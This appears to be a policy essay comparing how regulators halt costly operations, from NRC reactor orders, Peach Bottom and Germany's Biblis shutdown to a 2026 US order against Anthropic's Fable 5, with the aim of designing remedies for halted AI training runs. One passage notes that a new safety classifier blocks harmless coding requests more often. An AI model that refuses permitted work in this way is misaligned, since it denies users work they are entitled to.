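The first legal challenge came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The company is American, but its development team includes Canadians working in Canada. The order would have shut them out even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities.

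Legion sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion mainly argued that no statute gave Commerce the power to issue the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

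Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. To get the injunction, it had to persuade the court that waiting would do lasting damage. Legion argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The developer of a halted training run would make much the same argument.

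The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. There appears to be no public report of how the suit ended. With the order gone, the judge had little left to suspend or set aside, so the case may never have produced a ruling on whether export law applies to a hosted model.

Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit, and it does not appear to have challenged the June order in court itself. When reporters asked about the suit, it pointed them to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Anthropic was generally willing to sue the government, and was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in two courts. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that a California judge found the designation was retaliation, while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals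 court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. But in June, Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer talks that might succeed within days, and a lawsuit could have disrupted them.

### Who lost what?

There is no sign that the government compensated anyone. The remedies Legion reportedly sought would have restored its access but not compensated it for the days it had lost. Anthropic apologised to its customers, but its announcement of Fable 5's return does not mention refunds.

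The order was meant to improve safety, but it interrupted a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which was among the users who lost access. Legion said that the harm to its business was "existential". That seems doubtful, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days when it was switched off, and the older Anthropic models still worked.

Anthropic lost sales of its newest models and had to assign staff to the dispute. Some disruption continued after the order ended, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

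Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the losses from the shutdown. Anthropic described the June order in the prospectus for its share offering, which Reuters saw before the public filing. The Reuters story, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), quotes the company's warning that similar measures could do "significant reputational harm", but gives no sum for the shutdown. It also quotes a warning about "material revenue losses". That warning concerns the events of February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk, rather than the June order.

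Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company warned in it of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. The warning is a risk disclosure for investors and does not measure a past loss.

Even with full access to Anthropic's accounts, an expert would struggle to calculate the damage. Three days of launch sales are a poor guide to what sales would have been over the next 18 days. Some customers must have switched to Anthropic's older models, and the expert would have to subtract what they spent on those.

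### What would be different for a training run?

Legion could sue because it was already using the model. A halted training run has no users, so the developer would often be the only company with an immediate loss. Anthropic's behaviour in June suggests that a developer may well decide not to complain, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. If only the developer can appeal, even a wrong order might therefore go unchallenged.

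Anthropic also had the advantage of negotiating with its own government, which had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A developer facing an international body might lack this advantage, because the body would have no national industry to protect.

A developer whose training run was halted would also have less evidence to defend its model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that models already on the market could do the same things. The developer of an unfinished model could make that argument only if the halt order let it keep testing the checkpoint, and the argument would fail if the model was more capable than those on the market.

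The shutdown spread well beyond its target because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. An order to halt a training run could easily have the same problem. If a data-centre operator can't tell which chips belong to the halted run, it may switch off the entire cluster to be safe. Whoever drafts the order could limit the damage by first checking what the recipient can technically stop.

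The legal doubts about the June order would probably help a developer much less during training. They rest on the fact that users never have access to the weights, but the engineers who train a model often do. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat weights as the clearest case of controlled technology. If the Canadian company from the earlier example had rented its cluster in Virginia instead of Norway, an is-informed letter about the weights could bar its Canadian engineers from working on the model or taking the checkpoint home. That might halt the run without any order to stop training.

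## How do nuclear regulators order work to stop?

Nuclear regulators have been stopping expensive machines over disputed safety concerns for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, must tell a reactor's owner its grounds for a stop order, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no specifics. But an owner who contests the order has little chance of restarting the reactor while the challenge is pending, and the procedure provides no compensation even if the owner is right.

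### The American procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue an order to modify, suspend or revoke a licence under the current section 2.202 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Orders*). The order must allege violations, hazardous conditions or other sufficient facts, and state what the NRC proposes to do. The licensee then has 20 days, unless the order sets a different period, to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. It can demand a hearing in its answer. Other people whom the order may harm can also request a hearing if they meet extra conditions.

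The NRC can make an order take effect at once if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. It must also give reasons for making the order immediate.

A licensee that objects to an order taking effect immediately can file a motion asking a presiding officer within the NRC to set aside the immediate effect, either with its answer or sooner. The licensee must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence, and attach affidavits or other proof. The NRC's staff have five days to reply. The officer must then decide "expeditiously", but the rule sets no specific deadline.

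The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified who has to prove what. The licensee must first produce some evidence that the order lacks a proper basis. The staff must then persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect. The NRC has compared this fairly low standard to the probable cause that American police need for an arrest.

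In the nerve-agent example, the evaluators' logs would be excellent evidence of error, but the developer would first have to obtain them. If the officer hears live witnesses on the motion, the rule allows no subpoenas or discovery for that purpose. A developer that suspected a faulty test might therefore lose because it could not get the logs to prove it.

The officer may not suspend the order while considering the motion. If the licensee loses, the ruling is the agency's final decision on immediate effect, and the licensee can go to court. If the licensee wins, even by proving that the order was an error, it must stay shut until the commissioners who head the NRC act on the ruling, and the rule sets no deadline for them.

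The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed this motion because it thought a faster hearing would properly balance private and government interests, and added it to the rule only in 1992. The owners in the three American cases below did not have this option.

### Five reactors and a software error

The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a program called PIPESTRESS to check whether reactor pipes would survive an earthquake. An earthquake pushes a pipe in several directions, and part of the program added the resulting forces with their plus and minus signs, so opposing forces cancelled out. If one ground movement put a force of 30 units on a pipe and another put 20 units on it in the opposite direction, the program would record a load of 10. Real forces don't reliably cancel like this, so engineers normally square them, add the squares and take the square root, which here gives about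 36.

The nuclear power blogger Devanney writes in *Without regard to economic and social* that the program calculated earthquake loads at one-third to one-sixth of what they should have been. According to a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, somebody found the error while reviewing the stress caused by an overweight valve, and its significance was unclear for some time.

Between 10 and 13 March 1979, reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked at partial recalculations for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania and found several pipes stressed beyond the allowable limits. Stone & Webster had used the same computer code for FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and two reactors at Surry in Virginia. The NRC concluded that it was "prudent to assume" that safety margins might be too thin until all the affected calculations were redone with a different program.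 On 13 March it ordered all five reactors to shut. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, said the utilities had no chance of meeting the deadline and so had to close the plants, according to a press cutting in the NRC's files.

The recalculations that prompted the order came from one plant. Time's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Nightmare* reported that the NRC closed the five plants because it "was not certain" about their design. An AI equivalent would be a bug in the software that evaluators had used to clear several models. The bug would remove any good grounds for calling the models safe, without showing that any of them was dangerous. A body that halted all of them would probably be acting reasonably, though most of the halts might look unnecessary in hindsight.

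A letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 23 March suggested alternatives to a shutdown. In a reply it has since released, the NRC said that none of them would have dealt adequately with the problem (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2020). It did take steps to speed up the plants' return to service, according to another letter it has released (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024).

The reactors stayed shut for months while engineers redid the calculations. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total cost. The utilities had to replace up to 4.025 gigawatts of power, by Devanney's figures, and state regulators decided how much of the cost customers would pay. There is no sign that the NRC paid any of it.

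### Three Mile Island Unit 1

On 28 March 1979, two weeks after that order, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Unit 1, next to it, was undamaged and already shut down for refuelling. The NRC ordered the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, to keep Unit 1 shut down until the commission had held hearings on whether the reactor could run safely.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not vote for a restart until May 1985. In its decision, it conceded that the review had taken "considerably longer" than expected, and blamed a succession of events and new information after the formal record first closed in 1981. For example, investigators found that operators had cheated in their licensing exams. In February 1985, the NRC was still considering whether to reopen the record, and decided against it.

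Part of the delay came from corroded tubes in Unit 1's steam generators. The owner would have had to repair them before running the reactor even without the order. Anyone claiming compensation for six years of lost electricity would have had to subtract the time those repairs took.

Objections from outsiders also kept the reactor shut. Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked the NRC to wait for further hearings (The Christian Science Monitor, *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win*, 1985). Opponents went to court after the NRC voted to allow the restart, and the reactor did not restart until October, when their last attempt to block it failed. If a treaty let outsiders challenge a decision to let a halted training run resume, they could delay the run for months after the international body had approved it.

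The commission's justification for the order also shifted over time, from an accident at a neighbouring reactor to whether the company's staff were honest and competent. An order with no end date makes this easy, because the authority can investigate each new concern while the shutdown continues. MIRI's pause clause would have the same weakness.

GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a report by Congress's auditors, put the company's power costs for both reactors at $233 million in the year after the accident. The company was recovering only a small part of that from its customers and came close to a financial crisis. Unit 1 had a little under half of the two reactors' combined capacity, so a crude split puts its share somewhat over $100 million. At the same cost per megawatt, the five reactors with suspect pipes would together have cost their owners about $1.5 million a day.

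Pennsylvania's utility regulator ruled in 1979 and again in 1980 on how to divide the cost of the Three Mile Island accident. Some officials wanted power companies across the country to share it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that its job was safety, and that electricity rates were a matter for state commissions and the federal energy regulator. The agency that could keep the reactor shut therefore had no say in who paid for the shutdown, and its own budget did not shrink if it took another year to decide.

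### Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987, the NRC learned that control-room operators at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. It put inspectors in the control room around the clock, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The order, which the federal judge Gerry (1989) quotes in *Public Service Ent. Group v. Philadelphia Elec*, included findings that staff had slept or been inattentive for at least five months and that managers knew or should have known.

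The order kept the plant shut until the NRC approved a restart plan. One reactor got permission to restart in April 1989. The other restarted in December 1989, 32 months after the order, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology*, which the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert compiled from company reports and newspapers.

The operator, Philadelphia Electric, barely defended itself. In March 1988 its new management called the order an "appropriate action". It also decided not to contest a record $1.25 million fine, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The company still needed the NRC's permission to restart, so its agreement is weak evidence that the order was right, though the facts alone were bad enough to justify it. According to Three Mile Island Alert, Joseph Rhodes, a state utility commissioner, wrote to both sides that the fines could look like a way to clear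 the path to a quick restart. Anthropic had a similar reason to avoid a fight in June 2026.

Philadelphia Electric and a New Jersey utility each owned 42.49 percent of the plant, and two smaller companies owned 7.51 percent each. In July 1988 the other three owners sued Philadelphia Electric, alleging that it had mismanaged the plant and hidden warnings from them, including a 1986 letter in which an industry body called the plant's standards "unacceptably low".

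Philadelphia Electric replied that the co-owners had lost only money, so they could sue for breach of contract but not for negligence or other wrongs outside a contract. Judge Gerry refused to dismiss those claims, though he told the co-owners to rewrite their fraud allegations. In April 1992, five years after the order, the company settled for $130,985,000.

Estimates had put the total cost to the four owners at around $735 million, including $235 million for repairs, maintenance and new procedures. If the owners split that cost in proportion to their ownership shares, the three that sued lost about $423 million and recovered a little under a third of it. Philadelphia Electric would have lost about $312 million, close to the $300 million its spokesman calculated in 1989.

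The table lists who paid for some of the shutdown. The amounts may overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Electric | Settlement with the co-owners | About $131 million |
| Philadelphia Electric | Replacement power in 1989 that it did not try to charge to customers | About $57 million |
| Philadelphia Electric | Cut in customers' rates until restart, ordered by the state | $37 million a year |
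| Philadelphia Electric | Other shutdown costs that it agreed not to charge to customers | $24.3 million |
| Insurers of its former chairman and president | Settlement of a shareholders' suit, paid to the company after lawyers' costs | About $34.5 million |
| All four owners | NRC fine | $1.25 million |

The state had to decide which costs were the company's fault. One reactor had already stopped for refuelling on 13 March 1987, so the company would have needed replacement power for a while even if no operator had fallen asleep. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1989), its administrative law judge reviewed that outage job by job and blamed bad management for 14.3 days of delay between 31 March and 5 August, including 6.4 days spent exchanging the drives that move the control rods. The judge recommended that customers not pay for those days.

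Anyone calculating the loss from a halted training run could likewise subtract the days when failed chips or a planned evaluation would have stopped the run anyway. The amount would still be contentious, since a month's delay to an unfinished model has no market price. Even for electricity, which does have one, estimates varied. For April 1987 alone, Philadelphia Electric put the cost of the replacement power required by the order at $3.3 million, the state commission put it at $5.8 million, and the judge settled on $5.6 million.

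Long shutdowns are more common than these three cases suggest. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a critical study of American reactor safety, counts 38 reactors that had to close for at least a year in the 27 years after the Three Mile Island accident. When a plant no longer meets the terms of its licence, the operator usually stops it before the NRC needs to issue an order. There are therefore few contested orders from which to judge how well the appeal procedure works.

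### British prohibition notices

In Great Britain, a single inspector can order work to stop immediately by serving a prohibition notice under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The inspector must believe that the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation use these notices on nuclear sites, and other inspectors use them in factories and on oil platforms.

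The recipient has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which is independent of the inspectors. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the recipient asks for a suspension and the tribunal agrees. The American rule is less favourable to the recipient, because the NRC's presiding officer cannot suspend an order.

In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron* (2018), the UK Supreme Court decided what evidence the tribunal may consider. In 2013, inspectors on one of Chevron's North Sea platforms found corroded metal stairs and walkways leading to the helicopter deck. They served a notice because they thought somebody might fall through. Chevron later had the metal tested, and the results showed it was strong enough. The inspector argued that the tribunal should judge the notice only on what an inspector could have known at the time.

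The court disagreed and held that the tribunal had to decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice. The tribunal could use any relevant evidence, including tests done months later. It could therefore cancel the notice without finding that the inspector had behaved unreasonably.

Applied to AI, the Chevron rule would let a developer overturn an order that was justified when made but unnecessary in hindsight. In the nerve-agent example, the chemists' later findings could be enough to cancel the halt, even if the evaluators had acted properly. The American motion is narrower because a licensee uses it to challenge the basis of the order, although the licensee can raise more issues at the full hearing.

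The later evidence must still concern the danger at the time of the order. If Chevron had replaced the stairs, the inspector would have had a reason to lift the notice, but the replacement would not have shown that the old stairs were safe. The same would apply to a developer that trained a new safeguard into its checkpoint. The developer would also need permission to test the checkpoint during the halt, since Chevron won by testing the metal that the inspectors had condemned.

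Chevron got the notice cancelled but received no damages. The Act lets the tribunal cancel a notice or uphold it with or without changes, but does not let it award money for the time lost.

### A European body takes over a German factory

The NRC and the British inspectors are national authorities, but the European Commission has also had some power over individual nuclear companies since the 1950s under the Euratom Treaty. The treaty makes the Commission responsible for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material. If a company breaks the rules on safeguarding this material, Article 83 lets the Commission issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

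In 1990 the European Commission placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany, under administration after uranium left the plant for the United States without the required declarations. The European Court of Justice rejected ANF's challenge to the decision in January 1993.

The Commission's penalty against ANF was for bad record-keeping, and it changed who supervised the plant without closing it. But the legal route is close to the one an international halt order would need. The Commission acted against a company inside a member state, and the company could challenge the Commission in an independent court in its own name. Under MIRI's drafts, ANF would have had to persuade the German government to complain on its behalf. Article 83 also requires the host state and the Commission to agree on who will run the company.

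An appeal under Article 83 suspends the penalty, unless the Commission or a member state persuades the court to enforce it at once. This is the opposite of the American and British rules. Automatic suspension makes more sense for a penalty than for an emergency, since a warning or a change of management can usually wait. It would suit an AI body that was punishing a developer for misreporting its chips, but would be dangerous if the body had just found that a model could help build a weapon.

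The court took over two years to rule on a measure that can last only four months. Even if ANF had won, the judgment would have come far too late to keep it from being placed under administration, unless its appeal had suspended the measure in time. The treaty calls for a legal procedure to protect people whose interests are harmed by such penalties, but because ANF lost, the case did not test what the Commission would owe for a wrongful penalty.

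### Does the pattern depend on electricity customers?

None of these regulators appears to have compensated the company it stopped. Germany later paid utilities for the closure of their nuclear plants, but those closures resulted from a political decision to end nuclear power, not from a fault at a particular reactor.

One explanation is that a utility could ask its customers to cover the loss. At the time of the American cases, state regulators set electricity prices so that utilities could recover prudently incurred costs. A utility that lost a reactor through no fault of its own could ask to charge its customers for replacement power, and those customers could not easily buy their electricity elsewhere. If the utility was at fault, its shareholders paid. In effect, the states ran a fault-based compensation scheme funded by customers. Crumlish (1988) noted in *Philadelphia Electric Co.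 v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission*, the company's appeal, that Pennsylvania's regulator had refused about $58 million of replacement power costs for earlier outages at Peach Bottom and two other power stations.

An AI developer has no such fund. If it raised prices to pay for a halted run, many of its customers would switch to a rival. The halted model would also lose value as competitors released theirs, whereas a reactor that restarts after two years sells the same electricity as before. A rule that gave developers no compensation would therefore treat them more harshly than American rules treat a blameless utility.

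However, the link between customers covering losses and regulators not paying compensation is weaker than this suggests. General Public Utilities recovered only a small part of its first-year costs from customers and still got no money from the NRC. Chevron sold oil and ANF sold fuel to other companies, so neither could have a regulator add its losses to household bills, and the rules that applied to them did not promise compensation either. These two cases are weak evidence, because some condemned stairs cost far less than a closed reactor, and ANF lost its case. But they suggest that regulators would have avoided paying even if utilities had been ordinary companies. The customers' money probably made the lack of compensation easier for utilities to live with.

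Utilities may have been less reluctant to report problems, such as errors in pipe calculations, because they could hope to charge customers for the resulting shutdown if they had acted prudently. An AI developer with an alarming model checkpoint would not have that reassurance.

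## Who paid when Germany ordered reactors to close?

After the Fukushima accident on 11 March 2011, German authorities ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down or stay off for three months while experts reviewed their safety. That summer parliament passed a law that closed them permanently and set closing dates for the rest. Utilities challenged these decisions in the administrative courts, the Federal Constitutional Court and international arbitration. Germany eventually agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion over the permanent closures. The three-month halt is the part that resembles a paused training run. Nobody appears to have received compensation for it, although the courts found it unlawful in the one case they examined.

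### An order written in Berlin and signed in Hesse

Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced the halt on Monday 14 March. The German states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf, so each state had to issue its own orders. On 16 March the federal environment ministry sent them a legal justification to use. Two days later Hesse signed orders against the utility RWE, which owned the two reactors at Biblis. RWE had to stop Biblis A for three months and could not restart Biblis B, which was already offline for maintenance.

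*Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016), the report of a parliamentary inquiry in Hesse, reprints the order for Biblis A. Hesse relied on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary stop when the authority suspects a danger. It argued that well-founded uncertainty was enough for such a suspicion if nobody could completely rule out harm, and it described the halt as "utmost precaution". It made no safety finding specific to Biblis. The AI equivalent would be if a model trained in one country caused a disaster and an international body then halted every similar run elsewhere until it had reviewed them.

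The head of the nuclear department in Hesse's ministry told the minister he would rather not sign, and the state secretary signed instead. Federal officials had been drafting a more detailed justification, but they sent the states a short one that the inquiry judged legally defective.

Hesse was in a similar position to Norway in the earlier example. It was sued for enforcing a decision that others had made and justified. Its premier, Volker Bouffier, testified that Merkel had promised not to abandon the states if the utilities took legal action. Norbert Röttgen, the federal environment minister at the time, testified that he could not recall such a promise and said the states could have refused to act. The inquiry's majority concluded that the federal government had made a political promise and that the states had no real choice, but the majority was made up of Hesse's governing parties,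 which had an interest in blaming Berlin. By November 2012 the federal ministry was telling Hesse in writing that it wanted to withdraw from the arrangement. A host state would be wise to have such a promise written into the treaty.

### RWE wins because nobody heard it

RWE sued in Hesse's higher administrative court on 1 April 2011. The orders expired on 18 June, long before the court ruled. Expiry may well have ended Legion's suit over Fable 5, but RWE changed its claim and asked the court to declare that the orders had been unlawful. The court let the case continue because RWE seriously intended to claim damages and the claim was not obviously hopeless.

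In February 2013 the court ruled for RWE on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. Hesse had not given RWE a proper hearing. The order was also wrong in substance, because the conditions for a temporary stop were not met, Hesse had not used its discretion properly, and the halt was disproportionate.

In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal because of the missing hearing, which it called "a substantial procedural error", according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. The court therefore never considered whether Fukushima had justified the halt. RWE got its final ruling 33 months after the three-month order was issued.

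Hesse had written in the order that a formal hearing was unnecessary because RWE already knew the main contents and had commented on them in the media. Urgency would not have justified skipping the hearing either, at least for Biblis B. Maintenance there was due to last until 22 May, so Hesse had two months to hear RWE before the order affected that reactor. Hesse also did not correct the omission by hearing RWE while the case was pending. An emergency procedure that gave a developer even one day to reply might avoid this kind of defeat.

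In reply to *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, a written question from Schmitt, Gremmels and colleagues, Hesse's environment minister put the court fees at about €1.1 million and each side's lawyers' fees at about €0.96 million. The state had lost and expected to pay all of it, roughly €3 million. The minister left open whether the federal government would have to refund Hesse. Outside legal advice on 17 and 18 March 2011, while officials were preparing the closure orders, had cost €1,090.84.

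### The claim for the lost three months

In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the federal government in a civil court in Essen for about €235 million. RWE had earlier said it lost over €1 billion in 2011 because of the Biblis shutdown, so most of that loss presumably came from the permanent closure.

Even for the halt alone, RWE lost less than three months of electricity from the two reactors. If the maintenance had finished on time, the order would have stopped Biblis B from running for only the 27 days from 22 May. Biblis A lost nearly the whole period, but RWE had planned to take it offline on 17 June for a refit lasting until the following January. The new law took effect on 6 August, seven weeks after the halt ended, and RWE would have needed a separate explanation for any losses it claimed from those weeks.

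RWE had won because Hesse had not heard the company before issuing the order, and this gave the authorities another possible defence. They could argue that Hesse would have issued the same order after a hearing, so the omission had caused the company no loss. RWE would then have had to rely on the faults in the order's substance, which the Federal Administrative Court had not examined.

The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. SPD-Fraktion's *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an* (2016) reports that on 9 December 2016 the operators told parties in the federal parliament that they would withdraw their suits over the halt. This was part of a much larger bargain about nuclear waste. In the resulting contract, Bundesrepublik Deutschland's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* of June 2017, the companies agreed to drop a list of suits, pay both sides' legal costs and bring no further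 claims on the same facts. They also paid into a fund for storing the waste, and in return the state released them from future liability for storage. RWE's claim may have helped it in the negotiations, but the contract does not assign the claim a monetary value.

Companies that had not challenged the halt at the time did worse. EnBW claimed €261 million for the halt of two reactors, but a court in Bonn dismissed the claim in April 2016 (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). The judge noted that in April 2011 EnBW had publicly doubted the order's legality but said in the same statement that it would not sue (DW, *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*). E.ON lost a similar claim, also because it had not sued immediately (DW, *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*). EnBW had an unusual reason not to sue, since the state of Baden-Württemberg owned 45 percent of it.

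Expecting a company to challenge an order before it seeks compensation makes some sense, because an early suit might end the loss. But the rule would punish a developer that negotiated, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It would also be unfair under a treaty like MIRI's, which gives the developer no tribunal in which to sue.

### The permanent closure in the Constitutional Court

In 2002 Germany assigned each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still generate before closing. Parliament increased these amounts in late 2010, which would have kept the plants running for years longer. The law of July 2011 removed the increases and set a final closing date for each reactor, the last at the end of 2022.

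E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. It was unclear whether Vattenfall could invoke German constitutional rights, because the Swedish state owns it. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) admitted Vattenfall's complaint as an exception, relying on the German constitution's openness towards European law. An AI developer owned by a government outside the European Union could not count on the same treatment.

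The judges upheld most of the law. They ruled that the electricity allowances were not property in their own right, and that the companies could reasonably be expected to bear most of the limits on their property.

They found two faults, which the environment ministry (BMUV) summarised in a draft of the later settlement. The law offered no compensation for money that companies had invested in their plants between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011, when they could legitimately rely on the extra allowances. It also left Vattenfall and RWE, without adequate compensation, holding allowances from 2002 that they could not use up in their own plants before the closing dates. Parliament had until mid-2018 to correct the law (Clean Energy Wire, 2016).

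Parliament passed a compensation law in July 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never taken effect. It had needed approval from the European Commission, and under it the companies would not have known the exact sums until 2023 (Nuclear Engineering International). The government was therefore still in breach of a judgment issued nearly four years earlier.

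A developer could make the same reliance argument if an international body approved a training run and later banned it permanently. Its strongest claim would be for the money it spent between the approval and the ban. The argument is much weaker for a three-month halt, because the developer keeps the checkpoint and can still use what it paid for.

### Vattenfall's arbitration

Vattenfall had also begun a separate case in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. It claimed €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, and alleged indirect expropriation and unfair treatment, among other breaches.

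The tribunal's final document, ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), is mostly a chronology of procedural disputes. Germany asked the arbitrators to dismiss part of the claim at the start, and they refused in July 2013. The main hearing took place in 2016. In March 2018 the EU's highest court ruled in *Achmea* that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two EU states was incompatible with EU law. Germany argued that this ended Vattenfall's case too, but the tribunal disagreed.

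Germany then tried twice to have all three arbitrators removed. Both attempts failed, but the case was paused for more than six months in total while officials considered the requests. The parties also had to keep revising the damages figures, partly because Vattenfall was selling unused electricity allowances to E.ON and reducing its claim as the money came in. A second hearing, on damages, followed in November 2020. By then the tribunal had issued more than 40 procedural orders and still had not decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. The arbitrators called the length of the case "extraordinary" and blamed the case's complexity and the conduct of both sides.

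The arbitrators never decided the case. On 5 March 2021 the government announced a settlement with all four nuclear operators (Amelang, 2021, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*). Vattenfall would receive €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The companies agreed to withdraw their remaining suits, and Vattenfall and Germany each bore their own costs of the arbitration.

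### Which route produced the money?

The constitutional rulings explain most of the settlement. RWE received €880 million even though, as a German company, it had no treaty claim against Germany. About 95 percent of the money went to RWE and Vattenfall, the two companies that, according to the Constitutional Court, had been left with allowances they could not use. Vattenfall called the deal a "conservative implementation of the court decisions in Germany" in a statement reproduced in Industry EMEA's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*.

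The treaty claim may still have increased Vattenfall's compensation, because Vattenfall, unlike RWE, could offer to end an expensive arbitration. Vattenfall got about 30 percent of the €4.7 billion it had claimed. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, analysts had estimated that RWE could claim about €6 billion. RWE got about 15 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the analysts were guessing and the two companies had different amounts of electricity left over.

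Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that the government paid far too much, since investors usually inflate their claims and Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. He overstates Vattenfall's position somewhat when he says that Germany had lost all its objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal had rejected the *Achmea* objection but reserved the other jurisdictional questions, and it was still asking about some of them in October 2018.

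Pressure from the Constitutional Court and from the arbitration peaked at about the same time, so the timing does not show which one led the government to pay. The court published its second ruling on 12 November 2020, and the arbitration hearing on damages began nine days later. Without the arbitration, the government might have paid somewhat less or somewhat later, but it probably would still have paid something, because its own highest court had twice told it to fix the law.

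| Route | Who could use it | Time taken | Ground of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative courts, then a civil claim | The company that received the order, if it sued within a month | 33 months to a final ruling; the damages claim was still undecided in 2016 | No hearing; the lower court also found faults of substance | Order unlawful, no known payment |
| Constitutional Court | Companies with German constitutional rights, and Vattenfall as an exception | About five years to the first ruling, nine to the settlement | Wasted investment and unusable allowances | Parliament had to provide for compensation |
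| Treaty arbitration | Foreign investors only | Nine and a half years | None, as the tribunal never ruled on liability | Possible extra leverage for Vattenfall |

The €2.4 billion was also about an eighth of the €19 billion the industry had talked about, by WISE International's figures. Most of the difference was the value of running the reactors for longer, which the Constitutional Court had largely declined to protect. A developer that claimed the profits it expected from an unfinished model could have similar difficulty recovering them.

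Vattenfall's third route has since become harder for others to use. In 2021, RWE brought a case under the Energy Charter Treaty over the Dutch decision to phase out coal. The Netherlands went to the German courts, which ruled against an arbitration between an EU investor and an EU state, and RWE dropped the case (IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*). A Canadian developer training a model in Norway would not face that obstacle, because neither country belongs to the EU.

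## Could a developer claim compensation from a state?

The Canadian developer training in Norway would have a more basic problem than RWE had with its Dutch case, because Canada and Norway do not appear to have a treaty that lets a company from one take the other to arbitration. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) counts more than 2,500 signed investment treaties, but each one protects only investors from the countries that joined it. A developer's chance of compensation therefore depends first on its nationality and on where its chips are. Even with a treaty, it would probably recover nothing for a halt that was short, applied equally to its rivals and rested on a real safety concern.

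### Who can use an investment treaty?

In an investment treaty, states promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways. An investor that thinks a state has broken such a promise can usually bring a claim before arbitrators instead of the state's own courts. Typically each side appoints one arbitrator and a third presides.

Suppose an American developer owns a data centre near Seoul and is training a model there when the international body orders a halt, which a South Korean ministry enforces. The developer can use the investment chapter of the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. Investors in the American online retailer Coupang have already given notice of claims under that agreement. They allege that South Korea treated Coupang's local subsidiary more harshly than comparable Korean and Chinese companies after a data breach, according to the law firm White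 & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. (ISDS is investor-state dispute settlement, the usual name for this kind of arbitration.)

Investors must wait six months after the disputed event before they can file a claim under the agreement, so a four-month halt would be over by then. Even if it weren't, the arbitrators could award only money or the return of property. They could not order South Korea to let training resume.

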